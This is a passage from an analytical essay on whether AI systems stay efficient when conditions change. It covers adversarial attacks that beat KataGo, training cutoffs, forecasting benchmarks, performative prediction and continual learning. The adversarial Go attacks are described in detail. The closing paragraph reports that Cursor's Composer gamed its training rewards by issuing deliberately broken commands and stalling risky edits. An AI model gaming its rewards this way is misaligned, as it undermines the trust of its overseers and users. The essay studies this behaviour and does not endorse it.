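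On 10 August 2007, prices rebounded towards their earlier levels after funds had stopped selling, and funds that had kept their positions recovered some of their losses. The rebound didn't show that the strategy's normal profits had increased.

Chen and Welch found that published patterns in share returns offered little profit to investors in large companies after 2005. But they report averages for the whole period, so a pattern could have recovered for a few years without raising its average much. Liu's results suggest that some recoveries may have nothing to do with competition. If banks tend to launch strategies after good years and returns then fall back towards normal, returns should also improve after unusually bad years, even if the traders stay the same.

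Meng and Chen's model does allow for the type of recovery that Lo describes. In their equation, new mispricing keeps appearing while AI traders use it up:

new strength = old strength × (1 + g − β × I^κ)

The strength of a signal is the variance of its random changes, g is the rate at which new mispricing appears, and β is how strongly trading weakens the signal. I is the amount of similar trading as a fraction of the most the market can sustain, and κ is how sharply the weakening increases with more trading. Suppose g is 0.02, β is 0.25 and κ is 2. If trading is at half the maximum, the signal loses about 4% of its strength each time the AI systems retrain. If enough traders leave that trading falls to a fifth of the maximum, the signal gains 1% each time.

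At that rate, the signal would take about 70 rounds of retraining to double in strength, and traders would probably return before then. How often strategies recover in practice depends on how fast new mispricing appears, which we can't determine from the equation.

Researchers could look for such a recovery by extending the method Khandani and Lo used for August 2007, which measured how much companies' rankings on certain characteristics explained which shares traded heavily. If traders abandoned a strategy based on one of those characteristics, the link between that characteristic and trading volume should weaken once they had finished selling. Lo's account predicts that the strategy's returns would then improve, and that the link would strengthen again as traders came back.

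## Is an AI system efficient only under the conditions it was trained for?

A trading model can lose its profits without forecasting any worse, because competitors use up the pattern it found. Most AI systems don't depend on a profit that others can take, but they do meet conditions that their training data didn't cover, and someone may then be able to predict their mistakes. Whether a mistake ends a system's efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense depends on who can predict it.

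### Three kinds of error after a change

Take a program that learned to estimate house prices from one city's sales in 2024. Let e be the true price minus the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate, and let Ω be everything an observer knows. The program is efficient relative to that observer if

E[e | Ω] = 0

This is Fama's fair-game condition with the program's error in place of the excess return. Suppose the program's errors in its own city average zero and have a standard deviation of 5%.

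If the owner moves the program to a city with more varied houses, the standard deviation of its errors may double to 10%. The program is then less accurate, but it is still efficient relative to the observer if she can't tell which estimates are too high and which are too low.

Now suppose the program stays where it is and prices rise by 8% after its training data ends. Its estimates are then about 8% too low on average, and anyone who has seen recent sales can correct them. Because this error comes from *outdated information*, the program is no longer efficient relative to those people, but it is still efficient relative to someone who knows only what it knows.

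The program may also have learned that a large garden makes a house expensive. In the new city, the houses with large gardens stand beside a motorway and sell cheaply. Each house's description mentions the motorway, but the program gives it no weight and overvalues these houses year after year. This is a *blind spot*, an error the program makes despite having the information to avoid it. The program remains efficient relative to everyone until somebody finds the pattern, which requires studying its past estimates.

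### How a Go program lost to a beginner's trick

The board game Go is the clearest test for blind spots because its rules don't change, both players see the whole board, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move.

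Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weaker version, and used the copy's network to predict its replies. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

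The researchers trained a new attacker against the protected version of KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even against an unprotected KataGo using ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

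Human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead so large that a professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

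Players had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. KataGo therefore seemed efficient relative to nearly every human player. It stopped being efficient relative to anyone who learned to exploit the weaknesses, although neither the program nor the game had changed.

When a far stronger player, such as Magnus Carlsen at chess, makes an odd-looking move, an ordinary opponent should usually assume it is good. The Go program KataGo's failure to protect its ring of stones is an exception, because even a novice can easily learn to avoid that mistake.

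Self-play may explain why the weakness survived so much training. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, so does its opponent, which then doesn't attack the ring, and neither learns from the mistake. A market in which every trader used the same strategy would have a similar problem, because nobody could profit from the shared error.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a cyclic attack had already begun. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring of stones.

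*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table combines the results of both teams. Win rates depend heavily on how much KataGo searches, so rows with different numbers of visits are not directly comparable.

| Defence | What it stopped | Best results of newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing early | The passing trick | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
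| Practice from cyclic positions, May 2023 network | The original cyclic attack | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| The same, December 2023 network | The original cyclic attack | 91% at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 network | The original cyclic attack | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Nearly all wins by earlier attackers | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
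| A different type of neural network | Most wins by the original cyclic attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 91% in the third row came from a new kind of attack. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. All the other new attacks in the table on later versions of KataGo used rings.

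Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker to beat the latest KataGo and trained KataGo to resist it. With 256 visits, KataGo soon learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time. But a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The same attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made KataGo harder to exploit.

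The weakness might also come from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might judge a large ring piece by piece. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 search visits, but a retrained cyclic attack still beat it in 78% of games when the program used twice as many. This makes self-play a more likely cause than the type of network.

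Each defence worked against attacks KataGo had practised against but failed against close variants. To a human, the rings in the different attacks look similar and are about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

The defended versions may still be efficient relative to many opponents. Someone who knows only the 2022 attack can no longer predict a losing mistake, and finding a new one takes considerable computing. Wang and colleagues think that after much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing to be practical. Defending KataGo also takes a lot of computing, because someone has to find the attacks to train against. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

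A similar thing happened outside games, where *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a neural network that detects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of the attacker's successes. The network's accuracy on ordinary data also fell, from about 96% to 94.5%.

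No defence published since Tseng and colleagues' work appears to have closed KataGo's blind spot. A match in July 2026 attracted much more attention but didn't test the blind spot. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported the result, and *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026) described the games. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Korean player, started each game with a two-stone advantage, lost the first and won the next two. He won the last game by playing quietly and securing territory, and the technews account mentions no cyclic attack. Shin had a two-stone advantage when he won by ordinary play, whereas Pelrine had used the blind spot to win after giving his opponent nine stones.

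### Questions about events after training

Language models learn from text collected up to a *training cutoff*, and the world changes afterwards. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested how well the models of the time could predict events, using questions generated from daily news. Accuracy declined smoothly as the events became more recent. Giving the models related articles helped, but a clear decline remained. Models may lack recent facts, and even when an article supplies those facts, they may understand it less well because the world has changed since their training.

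*RealFactBench* (2025) compared how well models checked claims from before 2024 and from after the start of 2025. The accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, fell from 70.07% to 48.74%. This drop alone doesn't show that the model became less efficient, because the later claims may also have been harder, and accuracy doesn't measure whether anyone could have predicted which claims it would get wrong.

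Questions about facts that have changed are more informative, because a model that relies on its memory tends to give the old answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected facts whose values had changed since 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff among the models it tested. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 questions correctly (23.3%), which estimates how much it could infer from older knowledge. Anyone who knows the old and new values can often predict the model's exact mistake.

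Laws also change, and old versions remain widely available online. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asked 115 legal questions whose answers depended on changes in the law after the models' training cutoffs, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Without outside information, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.08 to 0.11 and ChatGPT 5.1 scored 0.18 to 0.21 on legal reasoning and on applying the correct version of the law. With web search, scores across all measures ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. When the models instead received passages from a curated collection of laws, they scored 0.78 to 0.88.

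Both are older models, and newer ones may search better. But the comparison shows that the quality of the source matters a lot. A search may return the old law, or a model may have the right page and not use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* studied the second failure by giving GPT-5.6 Luna and six open-weight model setups the same ten search results for each question. If a model repeats its old answer even when it has the correct page, the problem seems to be that it overlooks new information, and not only that its knowledge is outdated.

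The cutoff is also not sharp. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines and grouped the results by the year of each guideline. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. This may be because a guideline published shortly before the cutoff appears in only a few training documents, while older guidelines have accumulated years of citations. A model can therefore be out of date even about events before its cutoff.

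### Easy questions that models get wrong

A model can also make predictable mistakes when nothing in the world has changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, those five answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in 85.8% of the groups.

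Models' errors cluster on particular questions, so they get all 16 answers right much more often than the roughly 61% of the time expected if each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly every time. It failed almost the same questions on every attempt, so someone who had already seen it try a question could predict nearly all its failures on that question.

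Predicting failures on new questions is harder. When a model failed one variant in a group of four, it was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. But different models often failed the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with only 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. The failures of one company's model can therefore help predict where another company's model will fail.

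In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a famous riddle after someone had changed a key condition. A person who knows the riddle can predict both the mistake and the exact wrong answer. These errors resemble the habits Lo calls maladaptive, because the response suits the conditions in which the model learned it.

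Other errors are easier to expect than to correct. About 73% of wrong answers involved misreading an image, and many miscounts were off by one. Knowing that a model tends to miscount overlapping keys doesn't tell an observer whether its count is too high or too low. The observer would have to look at the picture, which people do well. The types of question that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

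The benchmark cannot show how common these mistakes are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual people who tried the 136 original questions without tools were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person, but they were still not efficient relative to that person on every question.

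### A tie with professional forecasters

Forecasting tests a model on events that have not happened yet, so recalling training data is not enough. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
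|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). This implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could be five or six points in either direction. Even a gap of that size would be far smaller than the 20-point gap in mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark. The bots therefore did about as well as skilled humans on new events, and anyone who claims that AI forecasts break down outside the training period has to account for this.

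A tie in accuracy doesn't make the bots efficient relative to the professionals. Suppose a bot gives an event a 60% chance and a professional gives it 40%. If their past errors were equally large and unrelated, the best estimate is about 50%, and the professional should expect the bot to be ten points too high. If the bot were efficient relative to her, she would have no reason to change its 60%. To test this, researchers would have to show professionals the bots' forecasts and see whether the professionals could make them more accurate by adjusting them.

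The result also depends on which bots took part. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, and four of the ten professionals outscored every bot. Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that bots tended to do better when they consulted more sources and when they searched again after reading the first results. Part of the bots' success thus comes from finding information that the underlying language model lacked.

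### Would a superintelligence correct itself?

A commenter on Arbital's article on efficiency argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The first premise is that an AI would correct any bias it knew about. The second is that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If a person could predict one of those errors, the AI could predict it too and would already have corrected it, so no error that a person could predict would remain.

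The argument works only if the AI is better than people at foreseeing its own errors in every case. Suppose an AI can foresee 90% of its errors and a person can foresee 1%. The AI is much better overall, but the person's 1% may lie among the 10% that the AI misses. We could define a superintelligence as something that never misses an error a person can foresee. The conclusion would then follow, but we still wouldn't know whether training will ever produce such a system.

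The argument also doesn't cover missing information. Yudkowsky supposes an agent that can repeat any reasoning a person uses, but even that agent can't repeat reasoning that starts from a fact it doesn't have. An AI that last received news in March cannot work out the result of a close election in April, however intelligent it is. It can recognise that its information is old and give a less confident forecast, but a voter who has seen the result still knows which way the forecast is wrong.

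The second premise also requires a system to keep assessing itself accurately when conditions change, but KataGo's self-assessment failed in the same positions as its play. In games it lost to the cyclic attack, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture. The same network suggests its moves and estimates its chances, and it learned to do both from the same practice games.

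More search helped KataGo judge the decisive positions more accurately, and the attacker's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million. Checking its own play therefore removed some of KataGo's errors, but it took a great deal of computation and did not work reliably.

Language models also cannot always identify where their knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated models' knowledge cutoffs by testing them on dated events, and found that the cutoffs stated by developers and models could be wrong by months or years. A single model may also have several partial cutoffs, because different stages of training added information from different periods. A model that places its cutoff too late may fail to check a recent fact. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, which made them more likely to invent answers.

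A model can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a question it could have answered correctly. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed the date in models' instructions. Although the researchers searched for harmful dates, only Meta's older Llama 3 models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The smallest of these models often questioned the date and refused to answer. Under one set of dates, 61% of the Llama-3.2-3B answers that went from right to wrong were refusals.

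For the other models, replacing one plausible date with another changed some individual answers but did not significantly reduce overall accuracy. This change in conditions altered which mistakes the models made without necessarily making those mistakes easier to predict.

Doubt is useful only if a model expresses it more often when it is wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The study did not measure how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so these percentages don't show that any model could recognise its own errors.

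In forecasting, people make the correction. According to Metaculus, most developers of winning bots adjust the probabilities that the model produces. If events that a model gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time, for example, the developer can raise those forecasts to 80%. When these adjustments improve forecasts on new questions, the model had a bias that it did not remove by itself and that an observer could have predicted from its past results.

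None of these systems is a superintelligence, so they can't refute a claim about one. But they show that a system can be very skilled at a task without being equally skilled at recognising its own mistakes in it. The comment's argument would be stronger for a system that kept learning from its failures. According to Arbital, an efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use. Wang and colleagues attacked a version of KataGo that could not change between games, and many AI systems are similarly fixed once their developers release them.

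### Widening the range of conditions

Looking things up and training on more varied data extend efficiency in different ways. A current source can remove errors caused by outdated information, as it did for most of the legal questions. It helps much less with a blind spot, because the system already has the information it needs. KataGo already had the whole board position, and the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam* contained the answers.

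More reasoning can help when a model has the facts but uses them badly, although it does little for a model that has misread an image. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon think for longer, the share of mathematical and symbolic groups that it answered with complete consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. For vision, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

Newer models do better at both. Complete consistency on vision questions rose from 30.5% in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% in Claude Fable 5.2. Kelly and colleagues don't identify the cause, which could be broader data, better training methods or a different design. Whatever the cause, a blind spot in one model need not persist in the next.

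For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more kinds of attack, since KataGo learned to resist any fixed attack with fairly little compute. They also suggest training a population of programs with different strategies, or letting a program update itself while an opponent searches for its weaknesses. Both would add opponents that don't share KataGo's mistakes, which self-play lacked.

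To test directly how far such methods widen the conditions in which a system is efficient, researchers could choose new conditions and ask people to write down, before seeing the system's answers, where it will go wrong and in which direction. The test should include people with newer information and people who have studied the system's earlier mistakes. If their corrections didn't improve the system's answers on average, the system would be efficient relative to them in those conditions even if it made many mistakes, so accuracy scores can't measure efficiency.

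## Does retraining restore an AI system's efficiency?

When market conditions change, traders whose forecasts no longer work lose money. An AI system has no wealth to lose, so its developer usually has to retrain it on newer data. How well retraining works depends on how fast the world is changing and whether the system's own predictions help change it.

### How far back to look

Suppose a program estimates the average price of similar houses in a city. Individual prices vary around the average with a standard deviation, σ, of $10,000, and n = 100 houses sell each month. The program averages all the sales from the last W months. If the true average rises by d a month, the average sale in this window is W/2 months old, so the estimate is too low by dW/2. A shorter window reduces the lag, but it contains fewer sales and so leaves more random error. The expected squared error is about

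d²W²/4 + σ²/(nW)

which is lowest when W³ = 2σ²/(nd²). In the table, prices are in units of $10,000, so σ is 1.

| Monthly rise, d | Window, W | Squared error from lag | Squared error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 months | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| 0.4 | 2 months | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.165 |
| 0.4 | Half a month | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If prices rise by $500 a month, the best window is two months and the typical error is about $870. If the rise speeds up to $4,000 a month and the owner keeps the same window, the typical error grows to about $4,060. Cutting the window to half a month, the best length at that rate, reduces the error to about $1,730, but the squared error is still four times what it was in the slower market.

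Part of the remaining error is predictable, because the estimate is $1,000 too low on average and anyone who knows prices are rising steadily can add the $1,000 back. The program could do this itself by fitting a straight line through the last two months of sales, which removes the lag but makes the noise term four times as large. The total squared error would be 0.02 instead of 0.03. But if prices suddenly started to fall, the line would keep sloping upwards for a while.

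These figures also depend on the program updating continuously. If its owner updates it once a month, the $1,000 lag grows to $5,000 just before the next update.

The learner has to choose a window without knowing d, much as a user of the fixed-share rule has to choose a transfer rate. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a method that chooses the window from the data alone. Its error is at most a constant multiple of the error bound for the best window.

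### Predictions that change the outcome

The house-price program predicts prices without affecting them. But a bank that uses a model to estimate the risk of default may charge risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence the outcomes they predict *performative*. The bank's data will change as a result of its predictions, and retraining on the new data will change them again.

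For example, suppose a navigation app forecasts that θ thousand cars will use a bridge, and 1 + εθ thousand then turn up. If the owner retrains the app to predict the latest traffic, the next forecast is

θ(next) = 1 + εθ

If ε is −0.5, every 100 cars in the forecast keep 50 away. Starting from a forecast of 500 cars, the next three forecasts are 750, 625 and 688, and they converge to 667. If ε is −1.2, the same starting forecast is followed by 400, 520, 376 and 549. Each forecast is on the opposite side of the stable value of 455 from the last, and 20% further away from it. In this case retraining makes the app worse, and anyone who has noticed the pattern can tell whether the next forecast will be too high or too low.

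Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β is the upper limit on how sharply the slope of the error measure can change, and γ is the measure's minimum curvature. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the forecasts settle when the size of ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2. If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this is not guaranteed.

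A stable model need not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a higher forecast of heads makes a coin more likely to land heads. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a forecast of 72.2%, and the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. A forecast of 75% would raise the true chance of heads to 72.5%. Although that forecast is slightly too high, its average squared error is lower (0.2000 against 0.2006), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An observer could correct the 75% forecast but not the 72.2% one, so the efficient forecast is the less accurate one. In a more extreme case, constructed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining settles on the model with the largest error of all.

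Data usually also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture of one part that responds to the model and one that doesn't. If half the drivers in the bridge example ignore the app, the effective ε changes from −1.2 to −0.6, and retraining settles again. But if the number of drivers who ignore it keeps changing, so does the stable forecast. Lee and Zrnic prove an upper limit on the total extra error from retraining, and this limit grows in proportion to how far the stable forecast has moved. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly, but may work badly when they change quickly and unpredictably.

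### New skills and old ones

A neural network stores many skills in the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an update that improves one skill can damage another. Researchers call severe damage of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual learning* is the attempt to learn new things without it.

Retraining can be useful in practice. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration while earlier configurations stayed in production, and the machines generated too much data for the company to keep it all. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration.

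The usual remedy for forgetting in language models is *replay*, which mixes older data into the new. *TiC-LM* (2025) updated language models on successive collections of web pages. With replay and suitable learning rates, the updated models did about as well as models trained from scratch every two years, which took 2.6 times as much computing in total. Without replay, the updated models lost much of what they had learned from older pages.

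Developers may not need to store the old data to prevent forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a small network to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition with three-digit numbers, one task after another. The forgetting disappeared when examples the network had generated were mixed into its training data. The same approach greatly reduced forgetting in more realistic tests, though the amount of forgetting also depended on model size and learning rates.

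A model also forgets less if it learns from its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. When both methods did equally well on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the model's earlier abilities. The model forgot more when its answers to the new task had moved further from those it gave before training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and traced this mainly to training on the model's own current outputs.

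Old skills matter because old conditions can return, as Lo expected would happen in merger arbitrage. Replay in a single model is roughly like the fixed-share rule in a group of forecasters, since both keep some of what has recently been useless in case it becomes useful again.

Preserving old knowledge can hinder learning when the old knowledge is wrong. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One test used Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 and others that did not. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, learned the changed facts best. Its score on them rose from 0.18 after the first update to 0.24 after the third, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

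SDFT, which trains a model while keeping its answers close to its earlier ones, did worse. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, although it had preserved skills best when the model learned three unrelated tasks. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, learned some of the changed facts without a similar loss.

The same study also tested models on predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days, updating the models on one year of reports at a time from 2015 to 2020. GRPO did badly because most of the reward was noise. SDFT's accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%, which would be remarkable for share prices, but its accuracy on years it had already trained on stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. Fewer later years remained after each update, so a model that usually predicted a rise could have got the same result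 if shares mostly rose in those years. No method did best under every kind of change, and the rankings may differ for larger models.

Long training may also weaken a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle, they taught a copy of the model Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. The two smallest models began to learn Vietnamese more slowly after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters did so after the seventh. The slowdown appeared later in larger models, but doubling a model's size did not double the delay. The problem also appeared when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout, so sudden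 changes of task were not the only cause.

By its seventh cycle, the 83-million-parameter model had read 280 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 3,000 per parameter. The largest commercial models have far more parameters, so it is hard to tell from these results when they would have the same trouble. Their developers can also start again with a new network, much as new traders enter a market without the habits of the old ones.

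### Learning on the job

A language model can also adapt without changes to its weights, by reading a record of its earlier work. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences of related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one codebase or correcting queries to one database. They scored only the first round of attempts at each task, before the model could learn from that task.

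With no memory of earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning after each round raised this to 37.0%, while including records of earlier attempts in the prompt raised it to 49.4%. Using both gave 51.6%. This 2.2-point gain over records alone is only about twice the standard error of either figure, so chance could account for some of it, but adding reinforcement learning improved the average under all four ways of choosing which records to keep.

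With the records, the model didn't have to rediscover how each system worked, but they also led it to take shortcuts. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a correction without first running a query that might have exposed a mistake. It had extended a habit that saved time on familiar parts of the work to parts that differed from task to task. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking.

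Changed conditions make such habits more costly. In one test from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, and halfway through, the tables get new names and some of the data change format. Asawa and colleagues measured learning as a fraction of the available improvement:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

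The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history available, achieved an average of 25.4% across six kinds of task. Agents often kept a wrong early belief even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Most systems with special memory tools did worse than a model that kept its full history. One of these memory systems, ACE, cost twice as much to run as the best system and gained only 8.6%.

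*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on a harder set of 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and kept the models' weights fixed. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels. Giving systems feedback and one chance to revise after a failure added 5.3 percentage points for the median system. These numbers reflect general ability as well as learning, because an agent that fails the first level cannot attempt the other four. Some of the 5.3 points may also come simply from having a second try.

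Feedback may not be scarce. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights could learn from the feedback their ordinary work produces. Recognising which earlier lessons are no longer true seems to be harder.

### Training against many rivals

Retraining on recent data prepares a system for recent conditions. Training it against many different opponents is meant to help it cope with ones it hasn't met. A program that practises only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as if it learned paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and then lost to rock again. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the highest rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, avoided this by training in a league. The league kept older versions as opponents and added "exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

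In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of the idea in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the programs and suggested changes to them, and the researchers kept the changes that worked. They first evolved a separate program to beat each of 294 human-written opponents. The evolved programs were specialists, each able to beat or tie only 27.9% of the opponents on average, although 96.3% of the opponents lost to or tied with at least one of them.

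They then ran the process in rounds, in which each new program had to do well against earlier winners. Over 96 runs with different starting programs, the winners became steadily better against human-written programs they had not faced before. One of the best beat or tied with about 85% of these programs. When each new program competed against the winners of up to ten earlier rounds instead of only the last one, rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%.

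A changing set of rivals therefore produced more general programs. Programs from different runs also began to behave more alike, although their code did not become more similar. This tendency was weak, and the trend implied that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Progress also slowed as the list of opponents grew, because each newcomer made up a smaller share of it. Like a long window in the house-price example, the long list protected against old rivals but slowed the response to new ones.

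The human-written programs in this test were not adapting to the new ones. An opponent that looks for a weakness is much harder to resist, as the repeated repairs to KataGo showed. The specialists' success also suggests this, since a search aimed at one particular program usually found a way to beat or at least tie it.

### Who or what makes the correction

A trader who loses money has less to bet with next time, even if nobody knows why her forecast was wrong. An AI model that makes the same mistake has just as much influence the next day, because the loss falls on its users. The model changes only if it can learn from the error while in use, or if someone notices the error and retrains the model.

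Retraining can be much faster than selection. A developer can replace a model overnight, while selection may take centuries to separate two share forecasters. Retraining can also produce a forecast that nobody held before, which selection cannot do.

Retraining can correct an error only if the new data contain evidence of it. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects a group of people who would have repaid their loans. The bank never lends to them, so its new data contain no sign of the mistake, and retraining on those data leaves it in place. A competing bank could discover the mistake by lending to these people and making a profit.

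Competition between AI developers sometimes works this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model, Composer. As often as every five hours, the company turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards, retrains the model, checks that it hasn't become worse and releases it. In trials that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor has also updated Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit, many times a day, using the suggestions that people accept or reject. Cursor wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months.

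This is close to market selection, since versions that users like replace versions they don't. It also shares a weakness with markets, which can reward patience or boldness instead of accurate forecasts. Composer found ways to earn rewards without writing better code. When a task looked likely to fail, it sometimes issued a deliberately broken command, because training discarded such cases. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor's staff had to notice these habits and change the rewards to stop them. They caught the second through monitoring.

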